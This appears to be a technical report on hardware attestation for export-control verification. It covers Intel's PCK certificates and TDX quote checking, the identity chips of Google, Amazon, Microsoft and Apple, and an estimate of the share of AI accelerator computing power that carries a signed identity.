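F stands for Intel's derivation function. As with AMD's VCEK, a security update gives the machine a new signing key. On a single-socket machine, the provisioning root key is in the processor's fuses. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) explains that Intel keeps a copy of this key, derives the PCK from it and issues the certificate. A thief who obtained Intel's copies could therefore probably sign as any of those processors.

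The PCK doesn't sign quotes directly. Two enclaves on the machine share the work:

1. The quoting enclave generates an attestation key. It also produces a report about itself that contains a hash of the key's public half.
2. The provisioning certification enclave checks this report and signs it with the PCK.
3. A program in the protected virtual machine requests a report from the processor and supplies the verifier's nonce. The report contains the nonce and the virtual machine's measurements.
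4. The quoting enclave checks that the report came from the same machine, then signs it with the attestation key.

The finished quote contains the virtual machine's report, the quoting enclave's report and both signatures, usually with the PCK certificate chain attached. Each signature closes one link:

| What is signed | Signing key | What the signature establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate authority's certificate | Intel's root key | Intel authorised this authority to certify machines |
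| PCK certificate | Intermediate authority's key | The PCK belongs to a genuine Intel machine at certain patch levels |
| Quoting enclave's report | PCK | The attestation key came from a quoting enclave on that machine |
| Virtual machine's report | Attestation key | The measurements and nonce came from that machine |

Intel says that only enclaves it has signed can use the PCK, but according to its DCAP orientation guide, customers can write and sign their own quoting enclaves. Because one enclave uses the PCK and another signs quotes, customers can replace the second without getting access to the machine's permanent identity. The quoting enclave for TDX is an SGX enclave, so a TDX machine needs SGX to prove anything to an outsider.

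### What the PCK certificate contains

Every PCK certificate has the same subject name, "Intel SGX PCK Certificate". To tell one machine from another, a verifier has to read the fields that Intel adds to the standard format:

| Field | Content | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| PPID (16 bytes) | Platform provisioning ID | One processor, or one set of processors with shared keys |
| Platform instance ID (16 bytes) | Identifier of that set; only on multi-socket machines | One set of processors with shared keys |
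| FMSPC (6 bytes) | Processor family, model, stepping (silicon revision), platform type and any custom version | A model |
| SGX type | Standard or scalable | A broad class of machine |
| PCE-ID (2 bytes) | Version of the provisioning certification enclave that generates the PPID and PCK | A software version |
| 16 component security versions | Patch level of each hardware or firmware component | A patch level |
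| PCESVN | Patch level of the provisioning certification enclave | A patch level |
| CPUSVN (16 bytes) | The processor's combined security version | A patch level |
| Dynamic Platform flag | Whether the owner can add processors to this identity | A setting |
| Cached Keys flag | Whether Intel stores the machine's shared keys | A setting |
| SMT Enabled flag | Whether each core can run several threads at once | A setting |

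The three flags appear only in certificates for multi-socket machines. A chip registry should record the PPID, because it stays the same when a security update changes the PCK. The FMSPC would help an agency check that a machine is the declared model, but machines of the same model share the same value.

Intel can revoke a single machine's certificate, which AMD has no ordinary way to do. Each Intel certificate has its own serial number, and each intermediate authority publishes a list of the certificates it has revoked. These lists may have grown considerably. Intel reported in the notes for DCAP version 1.24 that it had enlarged its verification enclave to support a long revocation list.

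### Why several processors share one identity

An operating system may move a running program from one processor to another. Johnson and colleagues explain that an enclave must get the same keys wherever it runs, or it could lose access to its own encrypted data. Intel therefore has the processors create a new set of keys for the whole machine, which it calls platform keys. The processors could share one processor's fused keys instead, but those keys would then leave the chip they identify.

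This arrangement applies to most large Intel servers. In its certificate service, Intel classes the Xeon Scalable and Xeon D families as multi-socket machines and the Xeon E family as single-socket. Because the platform keys don't exist until someone assembles the machine, Intel can't certify them in the factory. The Intel guide to multi-socket machines describes how an owner registers one:

1. On the first start with SGX enabled, the processors generate random platform keys. Each processor encrypts its own copy with its fused key, and the machine's start-up firmware, the BIOS, stores the encrypted copies.
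2. The processors create a platform manifest, a file that describes every processor in the machine. It contains a signature from each processor's own registration key, along with the platform keys, which only Intel's registration service can decrypt.
3. The owner sends the manifest to Intel.
4. Intel looks up each processor in its database of registration-key certificates and checks the signatures. It refuses the machine if any processor is unknown, revoked or incompatible with the others.
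5. Intel derives the machine's PCK from the platform keys and issues a certificate for its public half.

Every processor in a multi-socket server therefore has its own Intel-certified identity, consisting of a 128-bit registration ID and a signing key derived from the fused key. But the processors use this identity only to join a machine, and the PCK certificate that a verifier receives has no field for it. An agency would need Intel's help to find out which processors are in a server.

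Intel may be able to provide that help, because it has to identify each processor to check its signature. What it keeps afterwards depends on how the owner registers. In direct registration, Intel stores the platform keys in encrypted form and can issue new certificates without seeing the manifest again. In indirect registration, Intel derives the PCK from the platform keys, then discards them and keeps only what it calls platform metadata. It doesn't say whether this metadata includes the processors' registration IDs. An owner can't switch from indirect to direct registration for the same identity. Switching from direct to indirect is possible, but Intel continues to store the keys.

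Indirect registration reduces the damage from a theft at Intel, because Intel's database doesn't contain the keys of platforms registered this way. The owner has to keep the manifest, because Intel needs it for every new certificate.

Intel's records also can't provide a complete count of its servers. SGX works on an unregistered machine, but the machine can't prove its identity to outsiders. Intel provides a program that registers a machine automatically, but it doesn't run at startup by default. An owner with no interest in confidential computing may never register their machine.

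### What happens when someone replaces a processor

The identity can survive a change of processors, and the processors can survive a change of identity:

| Change | Does the PPID stay the same? |
|---|---|
| Moving the same processors to different sockets | Yes |
| Removing a processor | Yes |
| Installing a security update | Yes, but the PCK changes |
| Replacing a processor, with Intel's approval | Yes |
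| Replacing a processor when the owner has turned off the approval procedure | No |
| Resetting SGX to its factory state | No |

If the owner wants to keep the identity after replacing a processor, Intel has to approve the new one. The BIOS detects that the new processor has no valid copy of the platform keys, turns SGX off and writes a request. The owner sends the request to Intel, which checks that the processor is genuine and not revoked. Intel then returns a platform membership certificate containing the new processor's public registration key. After a restart, the machine uses this key to check the new processor's signature before giving it the platform keys.

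An owner could apparently replace every processor this way, one at a time, and keep the original PPID. Intel's guide doesn't discuss this case, but it permits each step.

Removal is a bigger problem for an agency that wants to count chips. Suppose it has registered a two-processor server under one PPID, and the owner takes out one processor and ships it abroad. The server still starts normally and passes every check, and its certificate has no field for the number of processors. According to Johnson and colleagues, a processor that moves to another machine must not keep using its old machine's keys, so the exported processor would have to join or create another identity before it could attest there. If the new owner registered it, Intel might recognize the processor from its old server.

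A factory reset, by contrast, produces new platform keys, a new PPID and a new manifest. Intel included it so that owners could reuse or recycle servers. If the owner of a registered server reset it without telling the agency, the agency would stop seeing the old PPID, and the server could appear to be a new machine. The agency would need Intel's registration records to find out that the processors were the same.

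Intel could still refuse to certify a particular processor after a reset. It checks every processor in a new manifest, so if it revoked a smuggled processor's registration-key certificates, no machine containing that processor could complete a new registration. The processor would still run ordinary programs, and even enclaves, but its machine could not attest under the new identity.

### Checking a TDX quote

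Suppose an agency sends a nonce to a protected virtual machine on a two-processor server and receives a quote. The agency already has a trusted copy of Intel's root certificate.

1. The verifier checks the root certificate against its own copy, then the signatures on the Platform CA and PCK certificates. It looks for both certificates on Intel's revocation lists.
2. It uses the PCK's public half to check the signature on the quoting enclave's report. It also hashes the attestation public key and compares the result with the hash in that report.
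3. It compares the quoting enclave with the identity that Intel publishes for it, including its signer, product number and security version. This catches an enclave that has a PCK signature but isn't Intel's quoting enclave.
4. It uses the attestation key to check the signature on the virtual machine's report, and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.
5. It reads the PPID and looks for it in the agency's registry.
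6. It reads the FMSPC and fetches Intel's signed list of patch levels for that model, which Intel calls TCB information.

The first five steps establish which machine answered. The sixth begins a separate judgement about whether the machine's firmware is current. Each entry on Intel's list gives minimum security versions and a status, with the newest entry first. A machine matches an entry if every one of its versions is at least as high:

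*s*ᵢ ≥ *S*ᵢ for all 16 hardware and firmware components

*p* ≥ *P* for the provisioning certification enclave

*t*ⱼ ≥ *T*ⱼ for all the TDX components

Small letters are the machine's versions and capitals are the entry's minimums. The verifier takes the status of the first entry that matches. (Newer versions of the TDX module, the firmware that manages protected virtual machines, need a further comparison with a separate list.)

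Intel publishes a sample list for the model 50806F000000. It has two entries, which both require version 2 of the TDX module. The newer entry requires version 11 of the provisioning certification enclave and has the status "UpToDate". The older one requires only version 5 and has the status "OutOfDate". Four invented machines that meet all the other minimums would get these results:

| Machine | Certification enclave | TDX module | Result |
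|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 2 | Up to date |
| B | 8 | 2 | Out of date |
| C | 4 | 2 | Not supported |
| D | 11 | 1 | Not supported |

Machine D has the latest certification enclave, but its TDX module is too old for either entry. One old component is enough to lower the whole machine's result.

Intel can also give an entry the status "Revoked", which means that machines at that patch level are not trustworthy. This affects every machine of the model that hasn't moved to a later patch level, whereas revoking a certificate affects one machine and makes the check fail at step 1. The owner of a machine at a revoked patch level may be able to fix the problem with an update. Intel has four more statuses for machines that need a change of settings, extra protection in the customer's own software, or both.

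Like a mismatched measurement on an Nvidia GPU, an out-of-date result doesn't by itself cast doubt on the machine's identity. The agency should worry only if the missing update fixes a flaw that could have let an attacker take the signing keys.

### How old can an "up to date" machine be?

A machine with the status "UpToDate" may lack security updates that are a year old. When Intel discloses a flaw and its fix, it usually publishes an "early" list of new patch levels the same day, but verifiers have to request it. By default they get the "standard" list, which commonly catches up 12 months later. The delay gives operators of large fleets time to install the update before their machines start failing checks.

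The delay used to be much shorter. In January 2023, Intel (2023) said it was about six weeks. Beekman (2025) reports in *Act now* that Intel allowed up to six months after its March 2024 disclosures and 12 months after its November 2024 ones. Beekman works for Fortanix, which sells confidential-computing products and raised the problem with Intel in September 2024.

Until 2025, verifiers had no reliable way to notice the delay. Both lists had valid Intel signatures, so an operator who hadn't installed an update could supply the older one. Intel now publishes a signed record of its successive lists, with a number and date for each. A verifier can use it to reject any list numbered below a chosen minimum. An agency would have to set that minimum itself, since the default still allows the full delay.

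### Checking without a live call to Intel

Many data centres don't let their servers connect to the internet, and their operators don't want customers' programs to stop working when an outside service fails. Intel therefore supplies a caching service that an operator can run on its own network. It stores the PCK certificates, revocation lists, patch-level lists and enclave identities.

The operator can fill the cache in three ways. A tool on each new server can collect the machine's identifiers, and an administrator then takes them to a computer with internet access and downloads the certificates. The caching service can contact Intel as soon as the tool reports a new server. It can also wait until a program first needs the data, but an outage at Intel could then interrupt the operator's service.

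Intel has signed everything in the cache, so a dishonest operator can't alter it. The operator can serve old data, but only for a limited time. In Intel's sample, the patch-level list is due for replacement after 30 days, and Intel tells operators to refresh each item before it expires. An inspector at a disconnected site could therefore work from a recent copy, but might miss a revocation from the past few weeks.

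The cache also keeps Intel from seeing individual checks, though Intel still knows which machines have requested certificates. With Nvidia's cloud verifier, every check goes through Nvidia.

### Who can see the PPID

Intel limits the exposure of the PPID before it issues a certificate. The server encrypts its PPID for Intel and gives the tool the 384-byte result, which the tool puts into the certificate request. The caching service finds a machine's certificates by another number, the QEID, which isn't a hardware identifier, so a program can find the right certificate without the PPID.

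The encryption no longer hides the PPID once Intel issues the certificate, which contains the PPID in readable form. A quote normally includes the certificate, so anyone who receives several quotes from the same machine can use the PPID to link them. The encryption mainly protects the PPID from someone who has the certificate request but not the certificate. Intel used to require an account for these requests, which limited who could use one to obtain the certificate. According to Intel's newer documentation, the account is optional, and anonymous users share a limit on the number of requests.

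### The scheme that hid the machine

Intel's earlier scheme, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), didn't let verifiers recognise individual machines. A signature showed only that some genuine Intel processor had produced the quote. The verifier sent the quote to Intel's attestation service, which checked it. Intel's *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* describes EPID as a form of direct anonymous attestation, which many TPMs also support, and says Intel chose it to protect users' privacy.

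EPID suited SGX on personal computers, but data-centre operators had different needs. They already knew which machines they owned, and some had requirements that conflicted with EPID's privacy protections. They also wanted to run their own checks without depending on Intel's service. Intel created DCAP for these customers and dropped EPID from its third-generation Xeon Scalable processors. According to Intel's *SGX Attestation Service Utilizing EPID*, it shut down the EPID service on 2 April 2025 because many products that used it were no longer supported and newer ones used only DCAP.

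This change helps an agency identify individual machines, because DCAP has neither anonymous signatures like EPID's nor a key that a cloud provider's servers can share, as AMD allows. A provider could still hide individual Intel machines by checking the quotes itself and giving outsiders only its own signed result. To identify the machines, the agency would have to require the original quotes with their PCK certificates.

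## What do identity chips built by cloud companies add?

Google, Amazon and Microsoft have each built security hardware that signs under the cloud company's own root certificate. Google, for example, uses its hardware to confirm that a server belongs to its fleet and contains the parts on a signed list. Certificates from Nvidia, AMD and Intel don't normally show whose server a chip is in. But the cloud company is vouching for its own machines, and its security chip usually identifies a circuit board, so a GPU on that board still depends on its maker for an identity.

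### Why operators add their own root of trust

Chipmakers' identity systems differ, but an operator that puts the same security chip on every board has only one kind of key to check across its inventory. Google engineers presented their chip, Titan, at the Hot Chips conference in 2018. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, reported that the engineers wanted to identify every element in the data centre securely. Live notes in AnandTech's *Hot Chips 2018* (2018) record that the solution had to be "vendor agnostic". Microsoft also designed its Cerberus chip to work with any make of processor or peripheral, according to FinTech Futures' *Microsoft looks to secure clouds with Project Cerberus*.

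Operators also want to control the firmware that starts each machine, because malware there can survive when the operating system is reinstalled. This firmware usually sits in a flash memory chip on the motherboard. *A Vendor-Agnostic Root of Trust for Measurement*, a Google paper, describes a security chip on the connection between that memory and the processor, where it can check the firmware from the first instruction.

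The Open Compute Project warns that cloud providers can't rely on purchase agreements alone to ensure products are secure. Machines also change after delivery. At Microsoft, thousands of servers go through maintenance every day, and the company checks each one before it can join the fleet and run customers' work.

The cloud companies' systems differ in what they identify and who can check it, as does Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from Apple devices:

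| System | What it identifies | Who holds the root | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Titan | The board or device that carries the chip | Google | Google |
| Amazon Nitro | A virtual machine, or an isolated part of one | Amazon | Anyone who receives a signed document |
| Microsoft Cerberus | The Cerberus chip, and so the board it is on | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | A server | Apple | Users' devices |

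### Google's Titan and its list of parts

Google designed the first Titan chips in 2014 and puts them on servers, network equipment and other data-centre hardware. Google's *Titan hardware chip* (2025) describes how each one gets its identity at the factory that packages and tests it:

1. In a secure room with no people inside, an automated machine connects the new chip to a Scribe, another Titan chip that runs the procedure.
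2. The new chip generates a random secret and burns it into its own fuses. The Scribe never receives the secret.
3. The chip derives a key pair from the secret and puts the public key in a file called a personalization manifest.
4. The Scribe signs the manifest with its own key and uploads it to Google's registry.

A thief who copied the registry couldn't sign as any Titan, because each chip's secret stays in the chip. AMD, by contrast, almost certainly keeps enough information to calculate its processors' keys. The Scribe is also a poor target, because it holds its signing key only in memory that is erased when the power goes off.

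When Google connects a new machine to its network, its systems look up the Titan's public key in the registry. In the original system, described in *Titan in depth* (Savagaonkar and Porter, 2017), a certificate authority at Google checked each chip's request against the registry before issuing an identity certificate, and a group of administrators had to approve it. A forger would therefore have needed a registry entry as well as a plausible request. A verifier that relies only on a manufacturer's certificate chain has no registry to check.

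At start-up, Titan checks its own firmware and then the machine's before letting the main processor run. It signs reports with its unique key and includes its firmware version in them, so Google can recognise a chip that still has a known flaw. Titan can also sign audit logs. It numbers each entry using a counter that can only increase, so even an administrator with full control of the machine can't delete an entry without leaving a gap.

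In daily operation, Google's machines identify themselves to one another with a separate key pair, which Google's internal authority certifies. Google (2024) explains that Titan encrypts the private key and releases it only if the machine started with approved software. If a version of the operating system's core has a flaw, Google can issue new keys that work only with a version without the flaw and revoke the old ones. Any machine still running the flawed version then loses access to the network. A server stolen from Google should also lose access once Google revokes its key, but the thief could still use its GPUs elsewhere.

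Titan identifies only the hardware it is attached to, so Google keeps a separate record of what else is in the machine. Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024) describes a signed file, called an attestation policy, for each machine. Google generates it from a hardware model that it creates when the machine is assembled and updates after repairs. The policy covers every root of trust that should be in the machine, and for each one it gives:

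- the root certificate for checking its signatures
- its unique hardware identity
- the firmware and measurements that Google expects
- its physical position in the machine

Before a machine receives work, a verifier sends a nonce to each root of trust and compares the signed replies with the policy. Google's example is a machine with one root of trust for the main processor and another for a network card. If a policy also listed eight GPUs, the check would fail when one was missing. It would also detect a swap that the chipmakers' certificates would not reveal: if someone replaced a GPU with another genuine one, the check would fail because the hardware identity would be wrong.

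A failed check is weak evidence of tampering. Google attributes most failures to bugs in new software, and its systems first try to repair the affected machine by reinstalling the software. A regulator who received only a count of failures would learn little about missing hardware.

Google recommends that each component's certificate chain lead back to its manufacturer, so Google's inventory builds on the chipmakers' identities rather than replacing them. Google (2024) also includes Caliptra in its security architecture, but names only broad classes of chip.

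Outsiders have no public way to query the registry or the policies. Customers can get signed results about their own confidential-computing environments from Google, which checks the evidence against approved values and its own rules. They can also use the chipmakers' attestation services. For *Challenging the Boundaries of CC*, the security company CENSUS used Intel's and Nvidia's services to test Google servers with Intel processors and Nvidia H100s.

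### Amazon's Nitro documents

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, moves much of the management of a server onto separate cards. The AWS document *The components of the Nitro System* identifies one of these cards, the Nitro Controller, as the root of trust for the whole server. The Nitro Security Chip, on the main board, holds the processors in reset until the controller has checked the firmware, and later blocks them from changing it. This matters most when a customer rents an entire server and runs software directly on it, without a hypervisor.

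The signatures that AWS offers to outsiders come from a higher level. A customer can set up a Nitro Enclave, an isolated environment for sensitive work, and request an attestation document from the hypervisor. AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* lists what the document contains:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Module ID | The Nitro hypervisor module that issued the document |
| Timestamp | When the hypervisor created it |
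| Registers | Measurements, including a hash of the enclave's software and a hash of its parent virtual machine's ID |
| Certificates | The signing key's certificate and the chain above it |
| Optional fields | A nonce, a public key and other data |

AWS publishes the root certificate, which is valid for 30 years, and a fingerprint for checking the download. Anyone who receives a document can verify the chain and signature with their own software, without asking AWS. This makes Nitro the easiest of the three cloud companies' systems for an outsider to check. However, AWS tells verifiers to turn off revocation checking, so they must rely on the certificates' expiry dates.

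None of these fields is a serial number for a board, processor or GPU. An agency could confirm that a particular virtual machine was running on Nitro, but it couldn't work out how many servers or accelerators Amazon had, even from a thousand such documents.

Ordinary virtual machines can get a similar document through NitroTPM, a virtual TPM. According to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, the two registers for the earliest start-up code hold constant values. This lets AWS update that code without breaking customers' checks, but customers can't use those registers to tell which version ran.

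The Nitro hypervisor assigns GPUs and other accelerators to virtual machines, so AWS needs its own record of which ones each server contains. In conference slides, AWS (2026) extends its promise that no operator can read customers' data to AI accelerators. That promise doesn't give an outsider a signed identity for each accelerator.

### Microsoft's Cerberus and later designs

Microsoft contributed Cerberus to the Open Compute Project in 2017. Each Cerberus chip has a unique key and a certificate chain that leads to a Microsoft authority, according to Microsoft's *Project Cerberus*. Measurements from the chip can be used to check the firmware of the server, all its peripherals and its management controller, which administrators use to run the server remotely.

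Checking a peripheral's firmware doesn't identify the individual device. If 10,000 network cards have the same approved firmware, they produce the same hash, so a technician could swap two of them without changing the result. To tell the cards apart, Microsoft needs a key in each one or a separate record of serial numbers.

Microsoft originally said Cerberus could help defend against threats including insiders with access to the hardware. It later decided that the management controller needed stronger protection from people with physical access, including a secure link to any external root of trust. Microsoft and Nuvoton therefore designed a controller with a built-in root of trust and support for DICE identities. Azure's current control module contains a controller of this kind, which Microsoft calls Hydra. The controller's identity belongs to the server's management hardware and doesn't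 show which GPUs the server contains.

Microsoft itself checks whether a server can join Azure. In 2023, however, it opened firmware security reviews to outsiders by setting up OCP SAFE with Google and the Open Compute Project. An outside review can find flaws in the firmware, but it doesn't let a regulator challenge a particular server.

### How Apple inspects a server before certifying it

Apple adds physical inspection to the cryptographic checks on its Private Cloud Compute servers, which originally all used Apple's own chips. Apple issues a server's certificate only after the finished machine has reached the data centre and passed inspection, as Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes.

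At the factory, Apple inventories the server's components and takes high-resolution images of them, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it again and compare data from independent sources, while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple then certifies keys that depend on a permanent secret in the server's main chip. An iPhone won't send data to a server whose certificate it can't validate.

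Apple also commissioned an audit of this process. Ernst & Young's *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) covers the year to 30 April 2026 and includes Apple's account of how it issues certificates. People from three Apple teams must take part in each signing session, which may cover thousands of servers. Software runs five checks on every server, and a server that fails any of them gets no certificate.

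The software also checks that the signing equipment hasn't issued certificates outside these sessions. This could expose an insider who certified a key that didn't come from a real server. The auditor concluded that Apple's controls were effective.

A regulator couldn't simply adopt that conclusion. The auditor intended the report for Apple and certain groups of its researchers and customers, and states at the front that other readers may not rely on it. The audit also didn't cover physical security at three companies that house some of the servers.

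Apple designed the chips, runs the servers and holds the root key, so no separate chipmaker can contradict it. If Apple tried to certify a server that didn't exist, the outside observer and the auditor would be best placed to notice. Apple built the process to catch attackers in its supply chain, and neither outsider was there to verify a chip count for a government.

In June 2026, Apple extended the service to Google's data centres. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes servers with Intel processors, Nvidia Blackwell GPUs and Google's Titan chips. Apple is now a customer checking hardware that other companies made and operate.

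Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two safeguards for running the service on Google hardware. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service, so nobody can change or remove an old entry unnoticed. If a compromised component could leak users' data, its software attestation must rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors.

InfoQ (2026) interprets the ledger as a way to track every component without relying on Google's own attestation. Apple doesn't claim this in its announcement. It also doesn't explain there who records a new component or whether outsiders can read the ledger, though it promised more technical detail later in 2026. The ledger is independent evidence if Apple's staff or an outside observer inspect the parts themselves, but if Apple copies the entries from Google's inventory, the ledger mainly stops Google from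 changing its account afterwards.

### Are these identities independent of the chipmakers?

The keys are independent. Titan's secret never passes through Nvidia, so a thief with Nvidia's signing keys still couldn't forge a Titan signature. But the two companies' signatures support different statements. Suppose Google's policy for a server lists a particular Nvidia GPU:

| Statement | Who vouches for it |
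|---|---|
| The GPU is genuine | Nvidia |
| The server belongs to Google's fleet | Google |
| The GPU belongs in that server | Google |

Google's list can be used to detect some false Nvidia certificates, because a forged GPU identity wouldn't be on it. Nvidia's certificate has no field for the server or its owner, so it can't be used to detect a false entry in Google's list. The operator's records therefore provide a useful second check for forged or swapped parts, but they are the only evidence of where each part is supposed to be.

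This is enough for the operator's own purposes. Google lists employees who abuse their access and outside attackers as threats to its architecture, but not the company itself. An export regulator has to consider that the operator itself might be the threat. If an operator sent one of eight GPUs abroad, it could sign a new policy listing the other seven, just as it would after an ordinary repair, and every later check would pass.

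Like a TPM, the operator's chip may stay behind when someone removes the GPU. Google can pair Titan with an accelerator instead of a main processor, which identifies the accelerator's board more directly, but Titan is still a separate chip.

These systems also cover only the cloud companies' own servers. In the alleged diversion of Supermicro servers to China, the declared buyer was a company in Southeast Asia. A GPU bought that way would have Nvidia's certificate but no identity from Google, Amazon or Microsoft.

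### What a regulator would need from an operator

The most important requirement is that an outside witness be present when the operator links a GPU to a server. The witness would compare the GPU's signed identity with the physical part and the server's own identity, and would have to repeat the check whenever a repair changed the parts. Apple's use of an outside observer shows that a large company can accommodate a witness at installation. Having a witness at daily repairs would be harder to arrange, so a regulator might inspect a random sample and require the operator to keep the parts it removed.

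The regulator would also need the history of each server's list. Google's policies describe the current machine, and Google revokes old policies when the hardware or software changes. An append-only ledger like Apple's would preserve the earlier versions. If the regulator held a copy, it could see that a list had gone from eight GPUs to seven and ask what happened to the eighth.

For remote checks, the operator would have to give the regulator the operator's root certificate and let the regulator send its own nonces to the server's security chip and to each GPU. If the operator only sent a result it had signed itself, the regulator would have to take the operator's word for it. Google's design already passes signed replies from each component through an untrusted controller to a remote verifier, so a regulator could in principle receive the same replies.

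Even then, the regulator would see only the servers the operator had declared, and would need the chipmaker's sales records to find the rest.

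## Which deployed AI accelerators carry a signed identity?

Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin data-centre GPUs have signed identities that outsiders can check. Hopper and Blackwell made up roughly 60% of the AI computing power that the five largest chip designers sold from 2022 to late 2025. It is still unclear whether most of the rest, mainly chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, have such identities. If no owners cooperate by switching their GPUs to confidential-computing mode, the share of computing power an inspector can check falls to about 35%.

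### Two Nvidia lists that seem to conflict

Nvidia's documents seem to give inconsistent lists of the GPUs an outsider can check. The outdated definition of GPU architecture in Nvidia's attestation claims lists only Hopper and Ampere, while its Fleet Intelligence platform attests only Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported the platform as generally available in May 2026.

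The two lists apply to different modes. The architecture definition is part of the check for GPUs in confidential-computing mode, while Nvidia's installation guide specifies that Fleet Intelligence attests GPUs outside that mode. An outsider can therefore check a Hopper GPU in confidential-computing mode and a Blackwell GPU in either mode.

Ampere appears only in the outdated definition. Intel lists only the Hopper H100 and the Blackwell B200 as GPUs that its verification service supports. Nvidia doesn't list Ampere among the generations that Fleet Intelligence supports, even for basic monitoring. Nvidia may have written the definition before it settled which GPUs to support. The definition still leaves some doubt, so the table below lists Ampere's certificate as "not documented" instead of "absent".

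It is less clear whether the H800 and H20, the Hopper GPUs that Nvidia modified for China to stay within US export rules, carry a signed identity. Nvidia describes attestation by generation, which would include both, but neither its Hopper instructions nor Intel's list names them. Intel's omission is weak evidence against them, because its list covers only hardware that Intel and its customers have tested, and Intel says other hardware may work too. An agency could settle the question by asking a cooperative owner for one H20's certificate chain.

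Blackwell identities also extend beyond the largest GPUs. Nvidia's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* announces confidential-computing support for the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, a server card that encrypts data sent to separate memory chips. The software Nvidia requires for this mode includes its local verifier. Nvidia limits Fleet Intelligence to data-centre GPUs, so its consumer cards have no equivalent documented check.

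### The product table

The table uses four labels:

- **Documented:** the maker, or a company that checks the chip, describes the feature.
- **Not documented:** the maker describes the feature for other products but not for this one.
- **Absent:** evidence rules the feature out. No product in the table gets this label, because a chip can contain a key that its maker has never described.
- **Not assessed:** the comparison doesn't cover the maker's security documents for this chip, so the chip may well have a documented identity.

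| Product family | Device certificate | Check by an outside party | Needs confidential-computing mode? | Source or related evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Volta | Not documented | Not documented | – | Gu and colleagues date the system to Hopper |
| Nvidia Ampere (A100, A800) | Not documented | Not documented | – | Named only in an outdated definition |
| Nvidia Hopper (H100, H200) | Documented | Documented | Yes | Intel for the H100; Nvidia for the generation |
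| Nvidia Hopper for China (H800, H20) | Probable, but not documented by name | Not documented by name | Probably | Nvidia for the generation |
| Nvidia Blackwell (B200, B300) | Documented | Documented | No | Nvidia and Nvidia's installation guide |
| Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | Documented through its attestation support | Documented | Documented only in that mode | Nvidia |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin | Documented | Documented | No | Nvidia |
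| Nvidia consumer cards | Not documented | Not documented | – | Nvidia limits the service to data-centre GPUs |
| AMD Instinct, MI300 to the current generation | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | AMD's VCEK certificates cover EPYC processors |
| Intel Gaudi and successors | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Intel's PCK certificates cover SGX and TDX machines |
| Google TPU | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Titan can identify an accelerator's board to Google |
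| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Nitro documents contain no accelerator number |
| Microsoft Maia | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Cerberus identifies a board to Microsoft |
| Meta MTIA | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | – |
| Huawei Ascend | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | – |
| Other Chinese accelerators | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | – |
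| Cerebras, Groq and Tenstorrent | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | – |

AMD and Intel both issue certificates for their server processors, but these don't cover the accelerators in the same server. A verifier could confirm that a server has a genuine EPYC processor without learning anything about its eight Instinct GPUs. Similarly, the cloud companies' security chips identify a board but not the accelerator on it.

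An accelerator's identity requires a private key that differs from chip to chip. A mention of "secure boot" on a data sheet doesn't show that a chip has such a key, because a chip needs only the maker's public key or a hash of it to reject unapproved firmware, and the maker can put the same value in every chip. An identity would count as documented only if the maker described the private key, its certificate and a command that makes the chip sign a nonce. Outsiders would also need the root certificate, without which only the maker or operator could verify the identity.

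### How much computing power has a signed identity?

Nobody publishes a count of certified accelerators, but sales estimates allow a rough calculation. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* tracks chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which it says supply the large majority of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI, a research group, expresses the total in H100 equivalents (H100e):

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ the same figure for an H100)

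Each of Google's TPU v7 chips can perform about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so one million of them count as about 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). This measure uses specifications on paper, and actual performance can differ.

Epoch AI broke sales down by chip in January 2026. Its estimates start in 2022 for Nvidia and Google and in 2024 for the others, and they end between September and December 2025, depending on the company. Adding up the median estimates gives these totals:

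| Family | Chips (millions) | Million H100e | Share of H100e | Signed identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell | 2.54 | 6.41 | 35.5% | Documented in both modes |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 4.31 | 4.31 | 23.8% | Documented in confidential-computing mode |
| Nvidia H800 and H20 | 1.61 | 0.34 | 1.9% | Probable |
| Nvidia Ampere | 1.02 | 0.32 | 1.8% | Not documented |
| Google TPU | 5.66 | 3.10 | 17.2% | Not assessed |
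| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | 3.50 | 1.88 | 10.4% | Not assessed |
| AMD Instinct | 0.79 | 1.02 | 5.6% | Not assessed |
| Huawei Ascend | 1.25 | 0.71 | 3.9% | Not assessed |
| **Total** | **20.68** | **18.08** | **100%** | |

The main shares follow directly, with small differences from rounding:

- **Signed identity, including the probable cases:** (6.41 + 4.31 + 0.34) ÷ 18.08 = 61%
- **An outsider can verify it, if owners switch Hopper GPUs to confidential-computing mode:** (6.41 + 4.31) ÷ 18.08 = 59%
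- **An outsider can verify it in normal mode:** 6.41 ÷ 18.08 = 35%
- **Unknown status:** (3.10 + 1.88 + 1.02 + 0.71) ÷ 18.08 = 37%

An outsider can't verify any of these chips without the owner's help, because each check requires someone to run software on the machine and pass the nonce to the GPU.

### The range and the assumptions

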